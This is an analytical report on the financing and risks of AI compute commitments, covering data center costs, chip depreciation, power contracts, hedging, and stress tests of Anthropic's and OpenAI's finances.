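On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity firms and perhaps governments to help finance its chips. She suggested that a government "backstop", or guarantee, would make borrowing cheaper and let OpenAI borrow a larger share of the cost. Taxpayers would then have replaced the outside guarantor in the $10 billion example, probably without the shares or chip sales that Google and Broadcom get.

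Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". Sam Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories. In late October, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. The credit would make data centers cheaper to build, but it would not protect their owners if the buildings later stood empty.

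David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He argued that the United States had at least five companies developing leading models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. This is a good reason not to rescue a single lab that has ordered too much, but a weaker one if all the labs have done so, because the survivors won't have the money or the demand to take over a failed lab's contracts.

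A general failure would still differ from a banking crisis. Governments rescue banks partly because depositors can withdraw their money in a day and businesses can't pay wages without a bank. If an AI lab went bankrupt, its models and the data centers it used would still exist, and a new owner could run them. The American government let WorldCom, one of the country's largest telephone companies, go bankrupt in 2002, and its network kept working.

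Governments have also rescued companies that weren't banks. The United States saved General Motors and Chrysler in 2008 and 2009 to protect jobs and suppliers, and in August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, partly for national security. A government that sees AI as a contest with China could support a lab or a chip supplier for similar reasons. It might use defense contracts or cheap loans, which are easier to justify politically than a rescue. If the losses reached insurers and banks, the government could also protect policyholders and depositors while letting the AI companies fail.

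Companies might build too much because they expect a rescue, even if no government has promised one. Bond prices give little sign that lenders expect one. Anyone sure that the government would protect CoreWeave's lenders could earn up to 15 percent at almost no risk by buying its bonds, and if enough investors had believed this, their buying would have pushed the yield back down.

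## Which of the chips, buildings and power can be postponed, reused or resold?

Chips make up most of the cost of an AI data center, and a company can buy them last. Land, a grid connection and a building take longer to arrange, but they cost less and keep their value longer. A company that secures these first can still back out of most of the spending quite late. Shortages of chips and memory have made this harder, because suppliers now want orders, and often payment, years ahead.

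### The parts of a one-gigawatt site

Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion, or a little under 70 percent, goes to chips, servers and networking. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) cites a Bank of America estimate of about 80 percent. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, needs more land than 450 soccer fields, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, but land usually accounts for only about 1 percent of the cost.

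The table adds cost shares from the research firm Bernstein, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The shares are approximate because they come from different estimates. Lead times are for the United States.

| Part | Share of cost | Lead time | Useful life | Value in another use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | About 1% | Varies by site | Does not wear out | Keeps most of its price |
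| Grid connection | About 5% for transformers | About 30 months, but up to 7 years in Northern Virginia | Decades | High for the next occupant, but fixed in place |
| Power equipment on site | About 10% | About 18 months with gas | 20 years or more for turbines | Another site can use the turbines |
| Building and cooling | Roughly 5–15% | One to two years | About 15 years | Another data center, after a refit |
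| Chips, servers and networking | 70–80% | Last to arrive | 4 to 6 years | Other AI work, at a falling price |

A site with a grid connection is easy to sell while power is short. "Power rules everything right now," a Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues. But if the whole industry had overbuilt, many such sites would be for sale with few buyers.

The 15-year life of the building is also uncertain. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips draws about 120 kilowatts, and in 2025 Nvidia announced 600-kilowatt racks for 2027. A hall that suits the older rack may need new cabling and cooling for the newer one. *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists frequent upgrades, dense power use and cooling among the main costs of AI data centers. A cloud company could fill the hall with conventional servers instead, but it would have paid for power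 and cooling equipment that those servers don't need.

### Ordering the chips last

Staging an investment means paying for it in steps, with a chance to stop before each one. For a data center, that means securing the land, power and building first and ordering the chips once demand is clearer.

Suppose the chips for a one-gigawatt site cost $30 billion and the rest of the site costs $14 billion. The finished site will be worth $70 billion if demand is strong and $24 billion if it is weak, and the two are equally likely. A company that orders everything at once gains $26 billion or loses $20 billion, an average gain of $3 billion.

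If the company can wait to order the chips, it still gains $26 billion when demand is strong. When demand is weak, it buys no chips and sells the empty building with its power connection. If it gets half its money back, it loses $7 billion, and the average gain rises to $9.5 billion.

A chip shortage reduces the benefit of ordering late, because the company may then have to wait in a queue. In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center $543 million, or about $5.4 billion for a gigawatt. Interest on the idle building raises the gigawatt figure to around $6 billion. The company could instead hold a place in the queue with a deposit, which it would lose if it decided not to buy.

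| Gain or loss, billions of dollars | Strong demand | Weak demand | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order everything at once | +26 | −20 | +3 |
| Order chips later, with no queue | +26 | −7 | +9.5 |
| Order chips later and wait a year for them | +20 | −7 | +6.5 |
| Pay a $6 billion deposit now and decide later | +26 | −13 | +6.5 |

The deposit is worth paying if

probability of weak demand × deposit < probability of strong demand × cost of the delay.

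With equal odds, the company should pay any deposit smaller than the cost of waiting. Ordering everything at once is better than waiting in the queue only if the wait would cost more than $13 billion. A landlord who rents out compute would have to wait a long time to lose that much, since the same model puts the cost of an 18-month delay at about $8.8 billion per gigawatt. But the model counts lost rental income and not the customers that an AI lab might lose to a rival, so a lab's losses could reach $13 billion much sooner.

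Hyperscalers have described their spending in similar terms. In July 2024 Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors that the company kept sites at various stages of development so it could add capacity quickly without committing too much money for later years. Microsoft said in January 2025 that more than half of its cloud and AI spending went to assets that would last 15 years or more. The rest went to servers, which it bought in response to signs of customer demand.

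By September 2026, Microsoft was spending mostly on short-lived assets. It still needs buildings, but it now leases many of them. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025) expected hyperscalers to shift to leasing because it takes less cash at the start and keeps them flexible. A 15-year lease, however, gives little flexibility.

### When the chips cannot wait

A company can buy its chips last only if suppliers will sell them on short notice. SK hynix is effectively sold out of memory through 2029, so a hyperscaler that wants servers in 2028 may have to secure the memory before it has a building for the servers. If the contract requires a deposit or a minimum purchase, the company can no longer avoid spending part of the $30 billion in the example.

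Customers of cloud companies are paying early too. Oracle said after its fiscal year ended in May 2026 that customers had prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of the hardware in its large AI contracts. In the following quarter, Oracle had $28.45 billion of capital expenditure and paid $17.97 billion of it after customers' prepayments, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Customers covered the remaining 37 percent or so.

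Prepayment helps Oracle, which has trouble raising money, but the customer loses the option to wait. A customer that has paid for its chips saves much less by abandoning the deal, though one that owns them can try to sell them.

Chips ordered early may also arrive before the building is ready. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that longer contracts with fixed delivery dates could leave chips in warehouses until power is available. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in November 2025 that he might have chips he couldn't plug in because he lacked "warm shells", buildings with power and cooling but no servers. If chips last five years, $30 billion worth of them lose about $3 billion in value during six months in a warehouse. Companies would not normally record this loss as depreciation.

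### How long does a chip last?

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, accused the hyperscalers of inflating their profits. He argued that they were buying Nvidia servers with a product cycle of two to three years but spreading the cost over a much longer period. He estimated that this accounting would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

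In 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft generally depreciated servers over six years. That January, Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Meta raised its estimate to five and a half years the same month.

| Assumed life of $100 billion of chips | Yearly charge | Value left in the accounts after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $50.0 billion | None |
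| 3 years | $33.3 billion | None |
| 5 years | $20.0 billion | $40.0 billion |
| 5.5 years | $18.2 billion | $45.5 billion |
| 6 years | $16.7 billion | $50.0 billion |

If a company pays $100 billion upfront for chips and assumes they will last six years, but they turn out to be worthless after three, it overstates its profit by $16.7 billion in each of those three years and then has to write off the remaining $50 billion. The assumed lifespan changes when the company reports the cost, but not the total.

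The gap is largest while spending is growing. A company that starts buying $100 billion of chips every year will charge $50 billion in depreciation in the third year if it assumes the chips last six years, and $100 billion if it assumes they last three. By the sixth year it will charge $100 billion under either assumption. Burry's complaint therefore matters much more during a boom like the current one than when spending is steady.

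A shorter chip life would also raise the real cost of compute. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year. That falls to $7 billion if the hardware lasts seven years and rises to about $13 billion if it lasts three. Epoch's figures for power use and prices imply an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion a year, so expecting seven years and getting three would cost about ten times as much as the electricity.

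Burry bases his argument on Nvidia's product cycle, but a chip still works after Nvidia releases a better one. Its owner should keep it running as long as the rent covers electricity and upkeep, unless something better could use the same space and power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that electricity generally costs less than 10 percent of revenue at American AI data centers with recent chips. Rents there could fall a long way and still cover the electricity.

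When power is scarce, the owner also has to consider what new chips could earn with the same electricity. At Epoch AI's estimates, a megawatt's worth of new hardware costs $30 million, or about $7.2 million a year with interest. The owner should replace the old chips if

yearly revenue from new chips − yearly revenue from old chips > $7.2 million.

If new chips would earn $20 million a year and the old ones earn $8 million, the owner should replace the old ones, even though they bring in more than ten times their electricity cost. If a chip shortage raises the old chips' revenue to $14 million, the owner should keep them. A power shortage therefore shortens a chip's useful life, while a chip shortage lengthens it. Companies faced both shortages in 2026, which may explain why they came to different conclusions about old hardware.

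Rental prices are some evidence that chips stay useful for more than two or three years. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that the company had rented out a batch of returned H100 chips, a model Nvidia launched in 2022, at 95 percent of the original price. In the quarter that ended in August 2026, Oracle renewed or resold all the processors that came up for renewal, at prices 20 percent higher than in the previous contracts. Most of them were at least four years old, according to Constellation Research, and 97.9 percent of Oracle's processors were in use.

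If a chip rents for more in its fifth year than in its first, it did not become worthless after three years. But both companies were describing their own hardware during a shortage. Some of Oracle's old contracts also predate ChatGPT, so their starting prices may have been low. Rental prices had fallen before, when Amazon cut them by up to 45 percent for some Nvidia servers in June 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also expect a large fall. In their model, a 100-megawatt site takes in nearly $200 million a month when its chips are new, but this could drop to tens of millions before the owner replaces them after four years.

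The companies could be right that chips last six years, and Burry could still be right that their current profits look too high. If a chip's earnings fall by 30 percent each year, it brings in 74 percent of its six-year income in the first three years. Spreading its cost evenly over six years charges only half of the cost to those first three. This makes profits look too high in the early years and too low in the later ones.

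### Microsoft's old chips at Oracle

On 6 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was winding down a contract to rent AI computing from Oracle. The companies announced the deal in 2023, when Microsoft was short of compute for conversational search in Bing (EconoTimes, *Bloomberg Reports Microsoft Is Winding Down Oracle AI Cloud Use*, 2026). Microsoft declined to renew the contract and had been switching off the capacity for several months. Oracle's servers used older Nvidia chips and no longer fit Microsoft's specifications, according to people quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). Oracle replied that demand for its earlier processors was still strong.

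Both accounts can be true. Hardware that no longer suits Microsoft may be good enough for a smaller company that can't get anything newer. If Oracle found such a customer at its usual 20 percent premium, it gained from Microsoft's departure. Nobody has reported whether Oracle found one, or how much the contract was worth.

Microsoft had reasons besides the age of the chips to reconsider its suppliers, so the evidence does not establish some commentators' conclusion that the largest renter of compute would no longer pay for old chips. DoNews' *消息称微软不再续签甲骨文 AI 算力租赁协议* (2026) reports that some Microsoft managers were unhappy with neoclouds' high prices and late deliveries, and that the company had pulled out of projects it considered risky. Microsoft was still staying in the rental market. ServerNews' *Microsoft выходит из соглашения с Oracle по аренде вычислительных мощностей* (2026) puts its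 commitments to smaller cloud companies at $80 billion, up from $60 billion a year earlier.

Microsoft also left when the contract ended, so its decision is little evidence of how easily a customer can leave early. It does show the risk that a cloud company takes when it signs a three-year contract for servers with a six-year life, because it has to find somebody to rent them for the other three at the market price at the time.

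### From training to inference

Companies can reuse most training hardware for inference. Training a large model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over a very fast network. Inference requires fewer chips for each request, so a company can divide a training cluster into many smaller groups and serve users from each. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that data centers will keep new chips almost fully busy with training, then move them to inference. They expect the average chip to be busy about 70 percent of the time over its life.

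Hyperscalers can also rent the chips out by the hour. St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues at Microsoft expect model development, inference and rental to compete for the same scarce hardware, and the most profitable use to get it (*Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, 2026). A lab without a cloud business has fewer choices, especially if its contract doesn't let it resell capacity.

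Converting a site from inference to training is harder than the reverse. A company that built a site for inference may have spent less on the network between its servers, and would have to rebuild that network to train a large model there. Differences in network design can be a problem even between two tenants who both want AI capacity. 凤凰网's *微软据报逐步终止甲骨文算力租约* (2026) reports that the neocloud IREN delayed some capacity from the end of 2026 to January 2027, and perhaps to the end of February, after Microsoft asked for a design change. That capacity could support more than $4 billion of revenue a year.

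Memory also limits what old chips can do. A model with one trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has at most 80 gigabytes, so it would take 13 of them to hold the model, without counting the memory needed for users' requests. A typical A100 server holds eight chips, so the model would have to run across two servers, and the link between them is slower than the links inside each one. Six of the newest chips in a GB200 rack could hold the same model.

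Requests also take up memory, and a long conversation or a large set of documents can take up a lot. St. Amant and colleagues examined one peak hour of Microsoft's traffic, in which about 70 percent of requests were short and 10 percent were long. When they served the two groups on separate hardware, the hardware for short requests could handle 14 times as many requests at once as the hardware for long ones. Separating the requests roughly halved the number of processors needed overall. Companies could perhaps keep older chips useful by giving them only short requests and small models, but the researchers did not test this.

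A remote training site can serve most users, because a signal can cross the United States and return in under a tenth of a second, and people already wait several seconds for a chatbot's answer. It may not suit those who need an instant response, such as in a live voice conversation. Legal and security rules can restrict a site's use more than distance does. ServerNews describes reports that a $3 billion deal between Microsoft and Oracle collapsed in June 2026 because Oracle's cloud lacked a security approval for American government data. Oracle disputed those reports.

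AI chips are poorly suited to ordinary cloud work. Most websites and databases run on general-purpose processors and can't use the thousands of parallel calculations that make AI chips valuable. A company could run some of this work on idle AI servers, but it would earn far too little to recover the servers' cost.

### Power contracts

A company can resell electricity more easily than chips because every customer on the same grid uses the same product. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) points out that many AI developers generate power on site or sign power purchase agreements, which are long contracts to buy a plant's output at an agreed price. In 2024, for instance, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

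Power contracts are long commitments but not especially expensive ones. By Epoch AI's estimates, a one-gigawatt site uses about 7.1 million megawatt-hours a year. If its owner had agreed to pay $60 per megawatt-hour and then closed the site, it would owe about $425 million a year. Reselling the power at $45 would recover three quarters of that and leave a loss of about $106 million a year. The loss would be larger if many data centers closed and pushed down local power prices, but it would still be small next to the cost of idle chips.

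On-site gas turbines let a company open a data center sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data center takes about 18 months from approval to first operation with its own gas power, compared with 30 months if it waits for the grid. On-site power costs more to run, and most operators see it as temporary until the grid connection arrives. They can then keep the turbines as backup or sell them, so the turbines are one of the more reversible parts of the site.

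But turbines now have long queues too. Industry analysts told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that large turbines take two to three years or more to arrive. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) gives lead times of five to seven years. A company that plans to use large turbines for quick power may have to order them well before its chips.

Reserving a grid connection used to be a cheap way to keep a project open, and many developers asked for far more power than they would ever use. Utilities worried that they would build lines for data centers that never came and that other customers would have to pay for those lines. In July 2025 Ohio regulators approved a new tariff for AEP Ohio, which serves the area around Columbus. A large new data center there must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years, including up to four years while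 it builds up its demand.

AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't generate it, so the minimum covers only the use of its network. If the network charge were $100 a year per kilowatt, a company that reserved one gigawatt would owe at least $85 million a year. Leaving the site empty for eight years would cost $680 million, or about 1.5 percent of the cost of a finished site. A speculator with no tenant probably couldn't accept that risk, though a hyperscaler could.

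In response, developers cut their requests to connect new data centers to AEP Ohio's network from about 30 gigawatts to 13. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers drop about two thirds of their power requests when they have to pay. Such tariffs make staging more expensive, since they charge companies for reserving power they might not need, but they may also shorten the queue for companies that do need it.

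### Why power companies may not build enough

High demand for electricity doesn't guarantee that power companies will build new plants. Crosier and colleagues show why with a model based on Texas. In the model, one investor owns all the generating capacity, and each new plant lets the investor sell more electricity but lowers the price of what it already sells.

An investor who owns 60 gigawatts of power plants and sells the power at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $2.4 million an hour. If one more gigawatt lowers the price to $39, the new plant brings in $39,000 an hour, but the existing plants bring in $60,000 less. The investor is worse off by $21,000 an hour before paying to build the new plant, even though the existing plants are very profitable.

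In the model, the investor chooses how much effort to put into completing new plants. If *v*(*s*) is the expected future profit with capacity *s*, and *δ* is the size of the next plant, the best level of effort is

*λ\** = max[*v*(*s* + *δ*) − *v*(*s*) − *ρ*, 0]^(1/(*β* − 1)).

Here *ρ* is the cost of starting to invest, and *β* measures how steeply costs rise when the investor builds faster. The investor stops once the gain from the next plant falls below *ρ*, however large the total value *v*(*s*) is.

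In the simulations, data centers add an average of about 6 gigawatts of demand a year, while investment falls toward zero as capacity accumulates. The wholesale price rises from $30 per megawatt-hour to between $46 and $49 over six years. With no new plants, the price would take ten years to double to $60.

The model probably exaggerates the problem. Texas has many competing power companies, and a small one that builds a plant doesn't care if the price falls for everyone else. When Crosier and colleagues instead let supply grow at roughly its recent pace, the average price after six years was only $33.43. Some of the fall in investment also comes from the model's assumption that plants have no value after the sixth year, although a gas plant can run for decades.

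Even so, a power company that already owns many plants has a reason to build slowly. A data center company can get around this by signing a fixed-price contract for 15 or 20 years with a developer that owns few other plants. The contract protects the developer if new supply pushes the market price down, but the data center company takes on that risk.

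## Do the commitments pay off in both a stall and a surge of AI capability?

The commitments pay off if AI capability and revenue both grow, and probably most of all if AI starts to speed up its own development. They lose money if capability stalls, or if revenue lags capability by years. A lab that orders more compute than it could use in a bad year is therefore betting on that growth, even if it calls the order protection.

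### When a hedge becomes a bet

A promise to buy compute later at a fixed price is what traders call a forward contract. Its gain is

*Q* × (*S* − *K*),

where *Q* is the amount ordered, *K* is the contract price and *S* is the market price on delivery. The market price will probably be high in a surge and low in a stall, so the contract is a hedge against a surge but adds to the loss in a stall. AI labs have reason to fear both.

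Suppose a lab can order compute now for $1 billion a unit. In a surge, nobody will have compute to sell, and if the lab has ordered none, it will lose $20 billion as its customers move to rivals. Each unit it has ordered, up to ten, improves that result by $5 billion after its cost. In a stall, the lab has work for only four units, which bring in $1 billion each, and anyone can rent compute for half the contract price. The lab can't resell what it doesn't use.

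| Units ordered | Result in a surge | Result in a stall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$20 billion | +$2 billion | $22 billion |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | +$30 billion | −$6 billion | $36 billion |

An order of four units is a perfect hedge, because the lab ends up in the same position in a stall or a surge. Ordering six more is a bet that adds $30 billion to the lab's result in a surge and subtracts $6 billion in a stall.

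The commitments may be a very good bet. By the newsvendor rule, the lab should order all ten units unless it thinks a stall is more than 83 percent likely. But to survive a stall, it would then need enough cash or suppliers willing to wait for payment. A right to rent out the six spare units at the stall price would halve the loss to $3 billion.

### Four possible futures

| Future | AI lab | Hyperscaler | Lender |
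|---|---|---|---|
| Capability stalls | Pays for compute it can't fill, and extra training gains little | Has empty capacity and tenants in trouble, but can usually cover the loss from other profits | Loses money on weak borrowers unless a guarantor or a sale of chips covers the debt |
| Capability rises but revenue lags | Has better models but runs down its cash | Collects rent until a lab runs out of money | Faces a similar risk, though a lab with good models may find it easier to refinance |
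| Both rise steadily | Fills its compute and earns a profit on it | Fills its data centers and earns a profit on them | Gets its money back with interest |
| AI speeds up its own development | Can keep pace with rivals, but may still be short of compute | Earns more on capacity it has not yet rented out, and on any shares it owns in labs | Gets the same interest, usually with less risk of default |

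A hyperscaler that rents compute to a lab at a fixed price gives up much of its possible gain from a surge, because the lab would pay the same price even if market rents tripled. In a stall, the lab still owes the same rent, but the hyperscaler can collect it only while the lab has money. Owning shares in the lab restores some of the gain from a surge, which is one possible reason for Amazon's large stake in Anthropic.

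Long contracts also give a hyperscaler less protection from a stall than their size suggests. Microsoft's business customers had committed to $677 billion of future purchases by the end of September 2026, up 73 percent in a year, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Posts 19% Revenue Growth as Azure Expands 48%* (2026). OpenAI's order from October 2025 probably makes up about a third of that total, and it would be the hardest part to collect if AI progress stalled.

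Lenders have almost nothing to gain from a surge. An investor in the unguaranteed notes that finance Anthropic's chips earns 8.5 percent a year whether the lab's revenue grows by a quarter or tenfold, and could lose the whole investment in a default.

Having compute doesn't guarantee a good result in a surge either. If one lab pulled far ahead, its rivals would still owe rent on compute that their customers no longer wanted. They could probably sublet it to the leader if their contracts allowed. A surge might also produce much better chips, which would lower the value of the old ones unless demand for compute grew faster.

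### A stress test on Anthropic

Anthropic is the easiest lab to test because its prospectus gives payment dates. It owes $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with $70.7 billion due by September 2027 and an average of $117 billion a year after that.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). This is slightly more than the preliminary figure of $16.8 billion and comes to about $67.8 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic would need 1.7 times that annual revenue to cover the $117 billion alone, and 3.5 times to keep earning $2 for each $1 of compute.

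Anthropic only recently reached $2 of revenue per dollar of compute, and it has probably already fallen below that. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company earned less than 70 cents per dollar of compute in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Its third-quarter compute bill was about $10 billion, so the ratio was roughly 1.7. Keeping it there would take about 2.9 times the third-quarter revenue.

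Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the quarter, which excludes stock-based pay and the charges for matching employees' donations, was $2.463 billion. That implies about $14.5 billion of costs. Compute accounts for about $10 billion, which leaves $4.5 billion of other costs, or $18 billion a year.

However, Anthropic has far more cash than it had at the end of September, when it held $131.9 billion. It then received $91.6 billion from its initial public offering in November, at $83 a share, and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies, all before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The three amounts total $249.5 billion. The seven companies include Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and Nvidia, so firms that sell compute or chips supplied more than a fifth of the new money.

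The table starts with that cash and assumes that Anthropic pays its commitments on schedule and orders nothing more. Other costs stay at $18 billion a year if revenue is flat or falls, and grow in line with revenue if it rises. Growth starts from the third-quarter rate. The table excludes taxes, interest and undrawn loans.

| Revenue after September 2026 | Lowest cash balance | Cash at the end of 2030 |
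|---|---|---|
| Falls 30% and stays there | Runs out in early 2030 | $77 billion short |
| Stays flat | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Grows 25% a year | $182 billion | $195 billion |
| Doubles each year until Anthropic runs out of compute | $250 billion, at the start | $457 billion |

With flat revenue, Anthropic would reach 2031, when its existing commitments fall to an average of $30 billion a year, with only $10 billion to spare. A 3 percent higher bill would use that up. Without the cash from November's share sales, Anthropic would run out of money in mid-2029.

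Anthropic doesn't need a surge to pay its bills, though. Revenue growth of 25 percent a year would be enough, and that would be a severe slowdown for a company whose revenue rose 47 percent in a single quarter.

If revenue doubled each year, Anthropic would instead have too little compute, so even $900.9 billion of commitments may be too small for a surge. At $2 of revenue per dollar of compute, $117 billion of compute can support $234 billion of revenue. Demand would pass that in the second year, and Anthropic would again have to rent expensive short-term compute or turn customers away.

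The size of the bill is the least certain input. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under compute contracts with no fixed price, which the official total leaves out. If half of that fell due before 2031, it would add about $25 billion a year. But $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or terminable. If those payments follow the same schedule as the rest, avoiding all of them would save about $28 billion a year. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, but Anthropic controls only some of the conditions.

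Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144 percent to 47 percent. If growth kept falling by two thirds each quarter, revenue would level off at around $84 billion a year, and Anthropic would reach 2031 with nearly $60 billion. Two quarters are too few to establish such a trend. Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed partly because Anthropic's models were weaker for a time relative to its rivals', and expects it to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

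Anthropic could also sell more shares. In early December 2026 they traded about 45 percent above the offering price. But investors would pay much less for them in a stall, when Anthropic would need the money.

### Customers who can leave

Most of Anthropic's customers haven't promised to keep paying. Usage charges made up 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow.

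In June, the company had $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. That is less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate, and it would cover 15 percent of the compute payments due by September 2027.

According to Rijo, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. This is good evidence that they find the product useful, but weaker evidence that they would keep spending in a downturn, because a company that can raise its usage ninefold in a year without signing anything can also cut it quickly.

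Kahn reports that Anthropic is trying to move business customers to multi-year contracts they can't cancel, with lower prices in return for a minimum spending commitment. These are in effect the same take-or-pay terms that Anthropic's suppliers ask of it.

Suppose a customer would normally spend $10 million next year but has a 30 percent chance of leaving. Anthropic's expected revenue is then $7 million. If the customer instead signs a fixed contract for the same usage at a 15 percent discount, Anthropic gets $8.5 million. The contract is a hedge because Anthropic gets the money even in a stall, when it needs it most, but in a surge it gives up $1.5 million and has to keep compute free for that customer.

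A minimum set in dollars also protects revenue from a price war until the contract ends. Anthropic's sales rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, about $600 million less than they would have without its price cuts and discounts.

To cover even half of its $117 billion annual compute bill, Anthropic would need customer contracts with minimums totaling nearly $59 billion a year, more than five times everything it had under contract in June. Customers who expect AI prices to keep falling will want large discounts before they sign.

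### Flat revenue and full data centers

In autumn 2026, OpenAI looked like a lab whose models were improving while its revenue lagged. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its own target, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Meanwhile, its agents were getting much better at research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October they completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks OpenAI gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

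Two months is a short time, and OpenAI's revenue had grown 50 percent between the second and third quarters. Annualized revenue is also partly a forecast, because OpenAI adds its subscription income to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

Competition explains at least part of the plateau. Some early testers disliked OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, and one did not recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Google was gaining users too. OpenAI told Forlini that annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. If customers are moving from one lab to another, the industry's revenue can keep growing while OpenAI's stays flat. That growth wouldn't help OpenAI's suppliers much, because they need OpenAI itself to pay them.

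OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet and expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026. At that rate the money would last nearly three years. But its February plan implies spending about $120 billion a year on compute. If revenue stayed at $50 billion, compute spending alone would exceed it by $70 billion a year, and the money would last less than two years.

Cloud companies, by contrast, were reporting a shortage of capacity. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) quotes Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, who told analysts in late October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." Revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48 percent in a year. Google Cloud's grew 103 percent to $30.7 billion, and its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said sales of complete systems built on Google's own AI chips had contributed meaningfully,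 according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* (Haranas, 2026).

Both sets of reports can be true because they measure demand from different customers. Cloud companies' customers include AI labs, which sell to the people and businesses that use AI. A lab that expects a surge in AI capability will rent every chip it can get, even if its own sales are flat.

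Busy chips are also poor evidence that users are paying. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about four times as much on computing for research and future models as on serving customers. A lab can keep its data centers full for years by training models, as long as investors provide the money. So the labs' revenue is a better early warning of a stall than how full the cloud companies' data centers are. But because of the shortage, a lab that needs more compute quickly will struggle to find it, and early orders protect against that.

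Investors seem to see the connection. CoreWeave's shares fell 12 percent on the day of the report about OpenAI's revenue, though trouble at Nvidia was also pulling down AI stocks.

### Is a surge already under way?

The leading labs disagree about whether AI is speeding up their research. OpenAI's measurements show clear but uneven progress. Its agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. Completing more tasks doesn't necessarily make the whole lab faster, since the tasks that still need people can hold up the rest.

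Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). By October, AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the lab's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed one model's unusually strong result to more compute and investment. In late November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless much changed in a few weeks or AI's help was only enough to keep progress steady.

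Anthropic is preparing investors for a surge. In its amended prospectus, which Rijo quotes, it warns that it may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz reads the original prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company with that plan can use spare compute to run research agents. OpenAI's median researcher already used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or around $600,000 in a working year.

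Forecasters are even further apart than the labs.

| Forecaster | Published | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027" | November 2026 | 35–65% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil, an AI researcher | November 2026 | About 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and full automation by 2040 in the median case |
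| Panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050 (median expert) or 2047 (median superforecaster), if it happens this century |

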